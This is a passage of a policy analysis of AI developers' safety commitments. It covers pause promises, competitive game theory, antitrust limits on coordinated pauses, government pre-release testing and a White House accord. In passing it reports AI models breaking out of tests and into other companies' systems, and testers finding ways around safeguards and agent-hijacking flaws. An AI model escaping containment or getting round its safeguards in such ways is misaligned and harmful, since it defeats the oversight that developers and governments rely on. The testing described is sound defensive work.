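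It is harder to establish how much harm the withdrawal did, since nobody seems to have counted the people who took a job or dropped an objection because of the promise. Some of the promise's benefits have outlasted it. Mowshowitz credits the policy with prompting OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write their own frameworks, and with inspiring parts of two state laws. He also suggests that a developer's refusal to do something now deserves more trust than a promise to refuse later, and credits Anthropic with holding its position in a dispute with the US Department of War.

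Despite their difference in tone, Karnofsky and Mowshowitz both think the old promise was unworkable. Karnofsky's argument is stronger against rules that let a company judge whether the condition for its own pause has been met than against promises in general. An outside body could have made that judgement, which would have removed much of the temptation to decide in the company's favour, or Anthropic could have promised a short delay instead of an open-ended one. If Karnofsky is right that staff felt great pressure when a pause was only a possibility, outsiders have good reason to doubt any company's assessment of its own models when a lot of money depends on it.

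The new public goals have had some effect. In February Anthropic set a goal of building, by January 2027, an internal system at least as good at finding ways around its chemical and biological safeguards as all the outside participants in its reward scheme combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it succeeded in October 2026, although it had been only moderately confident at the outset. That supports Karnofsky's view that reachable goals get work done, but it doesn't show what the company would do if a goal required it to give up a profitable launch.

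### Rivals' conduct in other frameworks

OpenAI and Google DeepMind had accounted for competition in their own frameworks a year before Anthropic's rewrite. In its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI reserved the right to lower its safeguards if another developer released a system with a high-risk capability and no comparable protection. To do so, OpenAI must rigorously confirm that this has happened, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards stricter than the other developer's.

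Google DeepMind argued in its Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 that its safeguards would protect society effectively only if all relevant organisations provided similar protection. It said that whether it followed its own protocols might therefore depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

OpenAI's clause is easier to check than Google DeepMind's because it requires a particular event and a public announcement. Google DeepMind allowed itself to relax its own precautions simply because other companies had not committed to similar protocols. It did not name those companies or say how similar their protocols had to be.

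The clauses respond to the same collective action problem that Anthropic cited, in which a company loses most when it holds back alone. But they also let each company justify weaker safeguards by pointing to the other. Suppose two developers have safeguards rated 10, and each may lower its own to one point above those of any less careful rival. If a third company releases a comparable model with safeguards rated 4, both may drop to 5. If they were allowed to match the third company, both could drop to 4. OpenAI's condition that it must stay stricter than its rival therefore slows the decline, but the least careful company can still lead all the others to weaken their safeguards. The requirement that overall risk must not rise meaningfully is more important, and OpenAI itself judges whether it has been met.

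### Sixteen companies and the White House

Beyond Anthropic's change of mind, a broader study assessed how far companies had visibly kept their promises. In July 2023 seven companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, such as testing models before release, sharing information about risks and protecting unreleased model weights from theft. Eight more companies, including IBM and Nvidia, joined that September, and Apple followed in 2024.

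Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, broke the commitments into specific actions and credited each company for those it had publicly shown it was taking. The average score was a little over 50%, and OpenAI scored highest with 83%. The companies that signed in July 2023 scored higher on average than those that joined later, perhaps because the first group included most of the leading developers, which attract more scrutiny and publish more about safety.

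Companies gave the least evidence that they were keeping their promise to protect model weights. The average score was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence, so a company that guards its weights well but never writes about it would score zero. In a hypothetical group of 100 companies, if 80 kept a promise and 20 of those published proof, 80 companies would score zero even though 60 of them had kept the promise. A score based on published evidence can therefore fall far below actual conduct. It can also be too high for a company that describes good procedures but doesn't follow them.

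The wording of the commitments adds to the difficulty because those that mentioned particular models covered only models more powerful than the best available in mid-2023. A company that never built such a model might not have to show that it complied with those commitments. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend that companies disclose how they are meeting their commitments, in a form that others can verify. Companies could do this for security commitments without publishing their defences in detail.

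### Grading the safety pledges

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, tries to judge the quality of companies' safety efforts as well as their openness. For the July 2026 edition of its AI Safety Index, seven reviewers assessed nine companies using 37 indicators. They found that developers had weakened their pledges to pause.

Anthropic's own texts support this finding about the company, so readers can check it without trusting the reviewers. The overall grades call for more caution. The Institute is not neutral, since in 2023 it organised an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. The panel is also small, with seven reviewers, so one unusually severe or lenient reviewer can noticeably shift an average. If six give a company 2 points out of 4 and the seventh gives it 0, its average falls from 2 to 1.7.

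An index that gives credit for written promises to pause will lower a company's score for admitting that it would not have kept one, while a rival that would also break its promise but has not said so keeps its score. If reviewers instead give too much credit for candour, a company can withdraw a promise without lowering its score. Grading companies separately on what they promise, what they do and what outsiders can verify would make both problems easier to see.

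### Google's weapons pledge

Companies have also withdrawn limits on how their AI can be used. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a contract to help the Pentagon analyse drone footage. Google decided not to renew the contract and published AI principles that listed uses it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violated international norms. It said at the time that it would continue to work with the military in other areas.

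Google removed the list in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, explained that there was now a global competition for AI leadership and that democracies should lead it. The company kept a general promise to respect international law and human rights.

Google's pledge had probably become more expensive to keep. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. This doesn't prove that Google changed its principles to win the contract, which is small for a company of its size. Its leaders may sincerely have changed their views on national security. But the staff protest that had made the pledge attractive was by then seven years old, and Google could delete the pledge without anyone else's consent.

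### OpenAI's profit cap

OpenAI's limit on investors' profits was harder to remove. When the organisation, then a non-profit, set up a company in 2019 to raise money, it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment. An investor who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion, and anything beyond the caps would go to the non-profit. The limit cost investors little while a hundredfold return seemed remote, but more as OpenAI grew.

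In May 2025 OpenAI announced that it would replace its cap on investors' returns with ordinary shares. Sam Altman wrote that the cap had made sense when a single company seemed likely to dominate advanced AI, but not in a world with many strong competitors. Investors had pressed for a simpler structure. SoftBank had made part of a planned investment of up to $30 billion conditional on a reorganisation by the end of the year.

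The change went through in October 2025. The non-profit received about 26% of the new company and a right to more shares if the company's value rises far enough. Whether it gained or lost depends on how successful OpenAI becomes. In a simplified example that ignores the right to more shares, the caps would have limited all investors to a combined 1,000. If the company eventually pays out 800, the non-profit would have received nothing under the caps and now receives 208. If it pays out 5,000, the non-profit would have received 4,000 and now receives 1,300. The new arrangement is better for the non-profit up to a total payout of about 1,350 and worse above that, which is the case of extreme success that OpenAI had designed the cap for.

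OpenAI could not remove its profit cap alone, because the attorneys general of California and Delaware supervise its non-profit. It had also planned to end the non-profit's control of the business, but dropped that part of the plan in May 2025 after discussions with both offices. The attorneys general let the rest go ahead in October, including the removal of the cap, after obtaining commitments on safety and governance. Outsiders with legal power had preserved the non-profit's control, which investors might have preferred to end.

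## Cooperation between rival developers

*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) recounts that in February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause unilaterally, but by June it wrote that it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers did so "in a verifiable manner". Rivals may not want to accept such an offer, and competition law may prohibit them from doing so.

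### Five factors

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), then at OpenAI, analyse careful AI development as a game. A company cooperates if it maintains an acceptable level of safety work, and defects if it cuts that work to move faster. Two companies can cooperate in this sense and still compete on everything else. Five factors make cooperation more likely.

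| Factor | When it favours cooperation | What can strengthen it |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | Each company thinks the other will probably cooperate | Evidence of what the other is doing |
| Shared gains | Both do well if both cooperate | Customers who pay more for safe products |
| Exposure | A company that cooperates alone loses little | Customers who stay with the more careful company |
| Advantage from defecting | A company gains little by defecting while the other cooperates | Fines, or liability for harm |
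| Shared losses | Both do badly if both defect | Fines, or liability for harm |

### A game with two companies

Suppose two developers must each decide whether to hold back a dangerous type of model or race to release it. Each gets a payoff of 4 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 3, because it wins customers but runs a greater risk of an accident, and the other gets 0.

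If a company thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p*, it can expect 4*p* from holding back and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) from racing. Holding back is better if

4*p* > 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*)

which means that *p* must be above two-thirds. Two companies that each put the chance at 60% will both race, although both would be better off if neither did and neither wants to exploit the other.

Now suppose that racing against a restrained rival is worth 5. Holding back is then better only if 4*p* > 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*). This requires *p* > 2, which is impossible for a probability. Even a company that is certain its rival will hold back does better by racing, because it gets 5 instead of 4.

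The general condition uses four payoffs: *a* if both hold back, *b* for holding back alone, *c* for racing alone and *d* if both race. As long as *a* is greater than *c* and *d* is greater than *b*, a company should hold back if *p* is above

(*d* − *b*) ÷ [(*a* − *c*) + (*d* − *b*)]

When the payoff for racing alone is 3, changing any one of the four payoffs by one point in favor of holding back lowers the trust needed from 67% to 50%. When the payoff for racing alone is 5, adding one point to the payoff for holding back alone has no effect, because a company would still rather race whatever its rival does.

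A fine can change that. If a regulator fines each company 1.5 for racing, the payoff from racing alone falls from 5 to 3.5, and the payoff from mutual racing falls to 0.5. Each company should then hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to do so. With a fine above 2, it should hold back even if it is sure its rival will race.

Making a race more dangerous is a less reliable remedy. When the payoff from mutual racing falls to −1 and racing alone still yields 5, each company holds back if it expects its rival to race, since mutual racing would be disastrous. But it races if it trusts the rival to hold back. Askell and colleagues note this exception, in which more trust leads to less cooperation.

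Companies also interact more than once. Suppose that every few months two developers play the harder game, where racing alone yields 5, and each threatens to race permanently once it sees the other race. A developer that breaks the truce gets 5 once and 2 in every later round, while one that keeps it gets 4 in every round. Keeping the truce is better if a developer values the next round at least a third as much as the current one. If the rival needs two rounds to notice, the threshold rises to 58%. Askell and colleagues warn that very rapid AI progress could make development more like a single round, which would weaken this reason to cooperate.

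Transparency is therefore most useful when companies would like to cooperate but doubt each other. In the easier game, a developer could let an auditor confirm that it isn't training a larger model, and if its rival's trust rises from 60% to 70%, both can hold back. In the harder game, the same audit changes nothing in a single round. Someone has to change the payoffs, such as a regulator that imposes fines or a rival that threatens to retaliate, and both need the evidence an audit provides.

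### Whether rivals would exploit a pause

If Karnofsky is right that some rivals would treat a pause as an opportunity, those companies would gain more from racing alone than from joining the pause. Just one such company may be enough to prevent a pause. Suppose a developer has four rivals, thinks each is 90% likely to hold back, and believes that a single racer would ruin the pause. The chance that all four hold back is 0.9⁴, or about 66%, just short of the two-thirds needed in the easier game.

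Rivals' public statements in 2026 were friendlier than Karnofsky's argument would suggest. After OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July, Sam Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its own model training and that developers might have to pace their progress, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). That month more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI down if it became necessary. The chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta both signed, Fortune (2026) reported. In September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for companies to improve their models' capabilities more slowly. Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably, as Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*

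Praise is weak evidence, however, because it takes little effort, and a rival that meant to exploit a slowdown would also have reason to welcome it. Altman's pause is better evidence because OpenAI lost time by it, but the company had an urgent problem of its own to fix.

*AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) argues that AI developers may not be in an arms race, since going fast is not clearly good for them even if they are selfish. In the model in *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026), firms sometimes release a product too early because they want a first-mover advantage, but sometimes wait to learn from their rivals' experiments. The model predicts that hasty releases are more likely when firms' technologies are more alike. This is worrying for AI because the leading developers build similar systems.

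*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. Above a critical market size, the firms race even though they expect to be worse off if they succeed. A firm might do this if it believes that someone will build the system anyway and would rather be the one to build it. Convincing developers that the race is bad for them might therefore not be enough to stop it. The model suggests that commitment devices, or having fewer firms, can help in some circumstances.

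Karnofsky claims only that some rivals would take advantage of a pause, and it would be surprising if none did. No leading developer has yet tested this by announcing an open-ended pause. Anthropic's training delay, announced on 30 November 2026, could provide some evidence if outsiders can learn whether its rivals speed up before January.

### What the Frontier Model Forum shares

Rivals already cooperate in a modest way through the Frontier Model Forum. Under their agreement of March 2025, its members can warn each other about three kinds of danger, as the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* sets out:

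- flaws in models, such as poisoned training data and "jailbreaks", which are ways of getting round a model's safeguards
- threats, such as groups trying to steal or manipulate a model, and the methods they use
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, for instance by helping people to make biological weapons or by letting a model act on its own

The Forum spent a year working out the agreement's scope with its members' experts and lawyers. Sharing is voluntary and open only to members. The agreement's three categories don't include launch dates, plans for training runs or decisions to delay a model. A member might learn that a rival's model can break into power grids without learning when the rival will release it, and neither company has to wait for the other.

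In the terms of the game, the agreement increases the gains from cooperation by letting a company fix a fault before anyone exploits it. It does less to build trust, because a company that receives a useful warning still can't tell whether the sender is holding back its next model.

The Forum has published little about how members use the agreement. Its *Progress Update* reports that they have exchanged security flaws, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures. The Forum has also used the agreement to develop guidance and test questions for prompts that could serve either legitimate research or an attack. It doesn't give the number of warnings or an example of a flaw that a member fixed because of one. Outsiders can't tell whether companies share the findings that would embarrass them most, or mainly those they lose little by sharing.

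The Forum plans to try sharing information with companies that aren't members, starting with other frontier developers. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* points out that neither Musk's SpaceXAI nor any start-up belongs to the Forum. Without such sharing, an outside company's model may have the same flaw as a member's model, and the outside company may be the last to learn about it.

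Members have also avoided some subjects, including distillation, in which a company trains a model on the output of a rival's model to copy its abilities. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have reported that Chinese companies do this to them on a large scale. The Forum's director, Chris Meserole, told Congress in June 2026 that members had been cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation. They had not discussed how to counter it, because of competition law.

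### When cooperation becomes collusion

Competition law, or antitrust law, exists because rivals can profit by agreeing not to compete. If all the bakers in a town agree to bake less bread, they can charge more for each loaf. In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between rivals under a "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. But they condemn some kinds automatically, whatever the reasons, and Felstead explains that agreements to restrict output are a standard example. A joint pause is an agreement to stop developing or releasing products.

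The table follows Felstead's analysis and, for exchanges of information, Just Security's.

| What rival developers do | How US law would probably treat it |
|---|---|
| Each decides alone to pause | There is no agreement, so the risk is low |
| They exchange details of attacks and faults | Some of this is probably lawful, but companies lack clear official assurance |
| Each hires the same auditor, whose findings trigger pauses | This is easier to defend, but it still works like a joint restriction |
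| They agree directly to delay training or releases | A court may find it illegal whatever the reasons |
| They stop because a statute requires it | Obeying the law is not a conspiracy |

Exchanging prices, costs or launch plans is riskier than exchanging information about jailbreaks. A company that knows a rival won't release anything before June can safely wait until June too, even if the two never agree to wait.

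Developers that cooperate for safety reasons may still violate antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association of engineers argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous work. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition itself was harmful. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about AI, because the danger could be catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who never bought the product. But a company's lawyers have to consider that it would take years of litigation to find out whether a court agrees, and that plaintiffs could collect triple damages if they won.

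The European Union has a similar ban in Article 101 of its founding treaty, which explicitly covers agreements to limit "technical development". In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. An AI pause would instead aim to make products safer, but it too would limit technical development.

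EU law makes an exception for agreements that bring real improvements, give consumers a fair share of the benefits, restrict competition no more than necessary and leave substantial competition in the market. Developers might persuade a court that a short delay to fix a proven fault meets these conditions. An indefinite halt to all larger models would be much harder to justify.

Shin-Shin Hua and Haydn Belfield examined many proposed forms of AI cooperation under EU law in 2021, including profit sharing. They suggest that companies can reduce the legal risk by designing their cooperation carefully, for example by keeping commercially sensitive information out of it. Two developers could give their test results to an independent expert, who would tell each only about faults in its own model. This approach works well for finding faults, but it can't remove the legal risk from a joint pause,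 because the purpose of a pause is to restrict output.

### Guidance and exemptions

American companies have less official guidance on collaborating with competitors than they used to. In December 2024 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which share responsibility for competition law, withdrew the general guidelines they had issued in 2000. According to the American Action Forum, the agencies considered the guidelines outdated, partly because they did not deal with technologies such as AI. In February 2026 the agencies began an inquiry into new guidance, and they took comments until 21 May (Justice Department, *DOJ and FTC Extend Deadline for Public Comment on Guidance*, 2026).

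Companies can also ask the Justice Department or the FTC for an opinion on a specific plan. Just Security objects that this often takes months, which is too slow for engineers who have just found a fault that may affect a rival's model. Official guidance also wouldn't protect companies from private lawsuits or state-law claims.

An exemption from competition law has a precedent in cybersecurity. In 2014 the US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission announced that competition law should not stop companies from sharing information about cyberattacks. Many companies still hesitated, so Congress put the protection into a statute the following year. That statute covers ordinary cybersecurity but not most of the new risks from AI.

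In July 2026 Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). The bill would let companies share information about listed risks, such as theft of a model by China, help with making weapons and the loss of human control over AI. Companies could also agree to delay training or releasing models if they first told the Justice Department which risk they wanted to reduce and what they planned to restrict. A one-page summary from Schiff's office lists Google among the bill's supporters.

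The bill puts the burden of proof on the companies, which would have to show that they acted in good faith and that no more than an insubstantial part of their conduct served another purpose. Even then, the Justice Department could ask a court to stop a delay likely to increase the overall risk.

This test may be hard for a joint delay to pass. A delay that gives safety teams more time can also save the companies money and protect their market shares, and a plaintiff would argue that this was part of the purpose. The bill would also keep the companies' notices secret, so the public would not learn from them what rivals had agreed. The sentence that rules out price-fixing and dividing up markets under cover of information sharing does not mention joint delays. For those, the main protections against abuse would be the purpose test and close scrutiny by the Justice Department.

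AI companies also asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. The Trump administration called this "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had already said in September that, in his personal opinion, people should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulations and an exemption (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). New rules may be too expensive for small firms to follow, and an exemption would then let the remaining large firms agree not to compete.

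Most of the experts who responded in November to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal antitrust exemption but thought official guidance would be useful. One warned that industries have long used safety as a pretext for anticompetitive standards. Another objected to letting officials weigh safety against competition at all, because they might then accept any fashionable social goal as an excuse for collusion.

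### An obstacle or an excuse

Competition law creates some risk for developers that cooperate. On 18 September 2026 four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that they had illegally agreed to improve their products more slowly. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) explains that the plaintiffs relied almost entirely on public statements. Amodei had written that some safety conversations would need a narrow exemption from competition law. Two days later Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one, and the next day OpenAI's policy chief confirmed the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

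The plaintiffs treat Amodei's request as evidence that the companies knew their conduct might be illegal. That gives other companies a reason not to ask in public whether a plan is lawful. These are only allegations, but the companies have to pay for their defence even if they win.

A small legal risk can be enough to prevent cooperation. In the easier version of the game, each company gets a payoff of 4 if both hold back. If the risk of a lawsuit reduces this to 3.5, each company must be 80% sure that its rival will hold back, up from 67%, before it is worth doing the same. If the risk reduces the payoff to 3, a company gains nothing by holding back even if it is certain its rival will.

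Just Security reports that employees of leading developers often say in private that their lawyers' concerns are a central reason for not collaborating more. The article was written by people who advised the senators' offices on the bill, so they have a stake in the question. But distillation supports their case, because the Forum's members want to stop rivals from copying their models and would profit from it, so they have little reason to invent a legal excuse for not discussing it.

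Other evidence that competition law discourages cooperation is weaker. A joint safety evaluation by OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025 covered only publicly available models. The International Center for Law & Economics cites a suggestion that competition law may discourage similar work on unreleased models. That is possible, but even without competition law, each company would have had a commercial reason to keep its next model away from its closest rival.

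OpenAI's conduct in September also shows that legal uncertainty doesn't stop all cooperation. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Evan Miller argues that companies already have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) go further and call the request for an exemption a ruse. Karpf points out that Anthropic was leading the race when it proposed that everyone slow down. A company in the lead has more to gain from a slowdown than one trying to catch up.

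Antitrust law is a good explanation for why rivals don't sign a formal agreement to pause, and for why an engineer at one company can't simply phone an engineer at another. It doesn't explain why a company fails to publish its own test results or test its models more thoroughly, since neither requires an agreement with anyone. One test of a company's sincerity is whether it submits a detailed plan for a narrow joint pause to the Justice Department and asks for an opinion. If the department refuses, the law is the obstacle. A company that never asks may prefer the uncertainty, although the September lawsuit gives it a better reason not to ask than it had before.

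### Pausing when a model fails a test

In 2023, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a scheme for coordinated pausing. As Felstead describes it, developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses work on it and the other developers are told, so that they can pause work on similar models. Researchers then investigate the capability and look for ways to make it safe. Work resumes once the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

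A failed test is a clearer trigger than a general feeling that AI has become too dangerous. But someone has to choose the test and decide what counts as failing it. If each developer does this for itself, the others have to trust its result.

Alaga and Schuett describe several ways developers could coordinate pauses. In the voluntary version, each company decides for itself whether to pause, under public pressure. This carries little legal risk, but a company can choose not to pause. In another version, the developers formally agree to pause, which makes the commitment stronger but greatly increases the legal risk. In a third, each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses. This partly solves the problem of trust, and Felstead considers it easier to defend in court. Lawmakers could also require the tests and pauses, which would largely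 remove the companies' legal risk.

A shared trigger, under which one company's failed test requires every company to pause, exposes each company to the others' failures. If five developers each have an independent 10% chance of failing a test in a given year, the chance that at least one fails is 41%. A company that expected to pause once in ten years might therefore have to pause about four times, usually because of another company's model. Careful companies might stay out of such an agreement because they would bear much of the burden of careless companies' failures.

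The scheme also depends on what counts as a "similar" model. If one developer's model is found to be good at designing viruses, a rival could insist that its own model is different because it was trained on other data. Every rival could claim such an exemption under a narrow definition, but a broad one would stop harmless work. Rivals would also learn from the notice of a failed test that a competitor may be ahead, which could lead any developer outside the scheme to speed up.

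It may be hard even to confirm that every company has paused, because an auditor would need to know what each company's computers are doing. Felstead observes that the features that make a pause effective, such as notification, verification and penalties for cheating, are also what a plaintiff would use to prove that a restrictive agreement exists.

### Promises that depend on rivals

A company can avoid some of these difficulties by making a conditional commitment on its own, as Anthropic does in Appendix A of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Broadly, Anthropic promises to at least match its competitors' safety efforts. It also promises to delay development if its leaders believe both that the company is ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant.

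The promise to delay restricts Anthropic less than its old promise to pause, because it applies only when the company has a lead. Suppose Anthropic is eight weeks ahead and needs 20 weeks to finish its safeguards. It can delay for eight weeks without falling behind, but after that it no longer has a lead and the promise stops applying, even though the safeguards need another 12 weeks. The promise is most useful when the company has a large lead and can fix the problem quickly.

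The promise to match competitors has a different weakness, which is that it requires very little of Anthropic if all the others do very little. If a rival improves its safeguards, though, Anthropic has to keep up, so one careful company can raise the standard at both.

Anthropic's own leaders judge whether the conditions for a delay have been met. They know their own models well but can only estimate what rivals have not released. A company that wants to avoid a delay can overestimate its rivals and conclude that it has no lead. Outsiders can read Anthropic's Risk Reports, but checking whether it has a lead would also require information about other developers' unreleased models.

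In June 2026, Anthropic came closer to a real bargain when it offered to pause if others did. The offer required several well-funded developers in more than one country to stop under the same conditions, and each had to be able to verify that the others had stopped. These conditions protect Anthropic from pausing alone, but a single developer could prevent the pause by refusing inspection.

A conditional promise by one company should be legally safer than a joint pause because it is not an agreement. But if several rivals publish matching promises, plaintiffs may argue, as the four consumers did in September, that the companies have agreed in public. Matching promises also would not settle how a pause should work. Anthropic acknowledged in June that a credible pause requires specifying what triggers it, what ends it and who decides.

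## Cooperation with governments and civil society

A joint pause needs someone to decide when it starts, check that every company has stopped and punish cheating. Governments are the obvious candidates, since they can demand records and impose fines. But a developer that opens its models to officials gives information to a state that can also regulate it, take it to court or cancel its contracts. Independent researchers and advocacy groups can offer a company less than governments can in return for information, and some campaign against it or sue it.

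### What a company gets for letting officials in

Governments know things that developers cannot lawfully find out. A company can't easily tell whether its model reveals nuclear secrets, because the government employees who would recognise them are not allowed to share them with the company. Anthropic therefore worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the American nuclear arsenal, on a filter that detects dangerous questions about nuclear weapons. In August 2025 the company reported that the filter had sorted conversations correctly 96% of the time in early tests.

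Officials can also warn a company about foreign spies. In the executive order on AI he signed on 2 June 2026, President Trump promised to protect American "intellectual property from exploitation and theft by adversaries", according to EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026). Governments are also large customers. Other customers may trust a model more if a public institute has tested it, but the British AI Security Institute limits this benefit by declining to call any model safe.

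In return, the company takes several risks. Officials who see its test results might decide that the industry needs stricter rules. The results might also become evidence in a lawsuit, or leak. In 2015 the US government discovered that hackers had stolen background-check records on 21.5 million people from its personnel office, so a developer has reason to doubt that officials can keep its secrets.

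Suppose a company would gain 6 from official help with a flaw and lose 50 from a new restriction. It will report a minor flaw if the report has a 2% chance of leading to a restriction, because the expected loss is only 1. It won't report a serious flaw if that chance is 30%, because the expected loss is 15. Officials would then hear mainly about minor flaws. They could change this by making their help with serious flaws worth more than 15, or by making reports less likely to lead to restrictions.

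But a promise not to act on reports is hard to believe. If testers learn that a model can help people make a biological weapon, the government will want to act, and most citizens would agree. The government in Kydland and Prescott's flood plain example had the same problem with its promise. Separating testers from regulators helps make the promise believable. The British institute is not a regulator and does not decide whether a company may release a model, but it is part of a government department, and ministers can read its findings.

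### Government testing before release

In 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report their safety test results to the government. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. Seventeen months later he signed an order setting up a voluntary review of "covered frontier models" before release, as PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* recounts. OpenAI and Anthropic had been giving the American institute access to new models under voluntary agreements since August 2024. By early August 2026 the administration had a framework for testing models up to 30 days before public release, and Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were taking part.

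Britain relied on promises from the start. In June 2023 Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give the government early or priority access to their models. In April 2024 Politico reported that most leading developers had still not let the British institute test models before release. Access then improved, and late that year the British and American institutes published joint tests of a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and of OpenAI's o1.

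| Question | American institute | British institute |
|---|---|---|
| What do developers provide? | New models, often with safeguards reduced or removed | Leading models, and sometimes their safeguards to attack |
| When? | Before and after release, with up to 30 days beforehand under the 2026 framework | Before and after release, by arrangement with each developer |
| What does the public see? | Very little by November 2026, when the institute had stopped publishing research | Selected reports, such as the one on Claude Mythos Preview |
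| Who can refuse? | The developer | The developer |

The testing has found real faults. In September 2025 OpenAI described two flaws that American testers had discovered in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined them with a known trick for hijacking such products could take control of a session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. Anthropic reported the same month that the two institutes had found ways around its safeguards, and that one of these had led it to restructure the safeguards. Both companies wrote their own accounts and chose problems they had already solved, so outsiders cannot tell what share of the institutes' findings led to a fix.

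Testers are much more likely to find a model's flaws if they have more time with it. If they have a 3% chance of finding a particular flaw each day, they have a 14% chance of finding it within five days and a 60% chance within 30. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups only days to evaluate its newest models, compared with several months for GPT-4. A developer can give the government a model late and still truthfully say that the government tested it.

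A review shortly before release also comes too late for a model that has already spent months working inside the company.

The public may never learn that a developer has refused to submit a model for testing. An institute could largely solve this by publishing a list of the models it received, with dates, which would reveal nothing about how the models work. A developer could then no longer hide a bad result, as companies do in Dye's model, by letting people assume no test had taken place.

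A developer also loses little by refusing to share information when the institute can't offer much in return. The American institute has a small budget and no permanent leader, so it may struggle to give advice useful enough to justify the risk of sharing.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026, after a summer in which AI models had broken out of tests and into other companies' systems, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), Dario Amodei signed for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia and Elon Musk for xAI, now part of SpaceX. Amazon and Microsoft, both members of the Frontier Model Forum, did not sign.

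The text fills one page. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers of control and auditing:

1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use. This covers cyber, biological and chemical risks, and the company should make sure that models do not hack into systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
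3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the work and receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards. The Accord says it may make sense to turn the steps into law "over time". Trump called it "morally binding", but it contains no penalty for a company that ignores it, as The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) points out.

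It also had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the government's AI task force. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House statement that followed.

| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting controls in place |
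| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could meet its deadline by hiring an auditor on 31 December and receive the first report in 2028.

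Supporters see the Accord as a reasonable compromise. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told NPR that it balances regulation with the freedom to innovate, including in safety. Basu reports that David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility". Sacks also argues that existing security laws would punish companies that neglect the problem. Zuckerberg and Amodei both called the Accord a start. According to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Trump defended self-policing partly on the ground that the models are very complex and hard for outsiders to get into. This fairly describes the information asymmetry between developers and outsiders, but that asymmetry is also the usual argument for giving outsiders more access.

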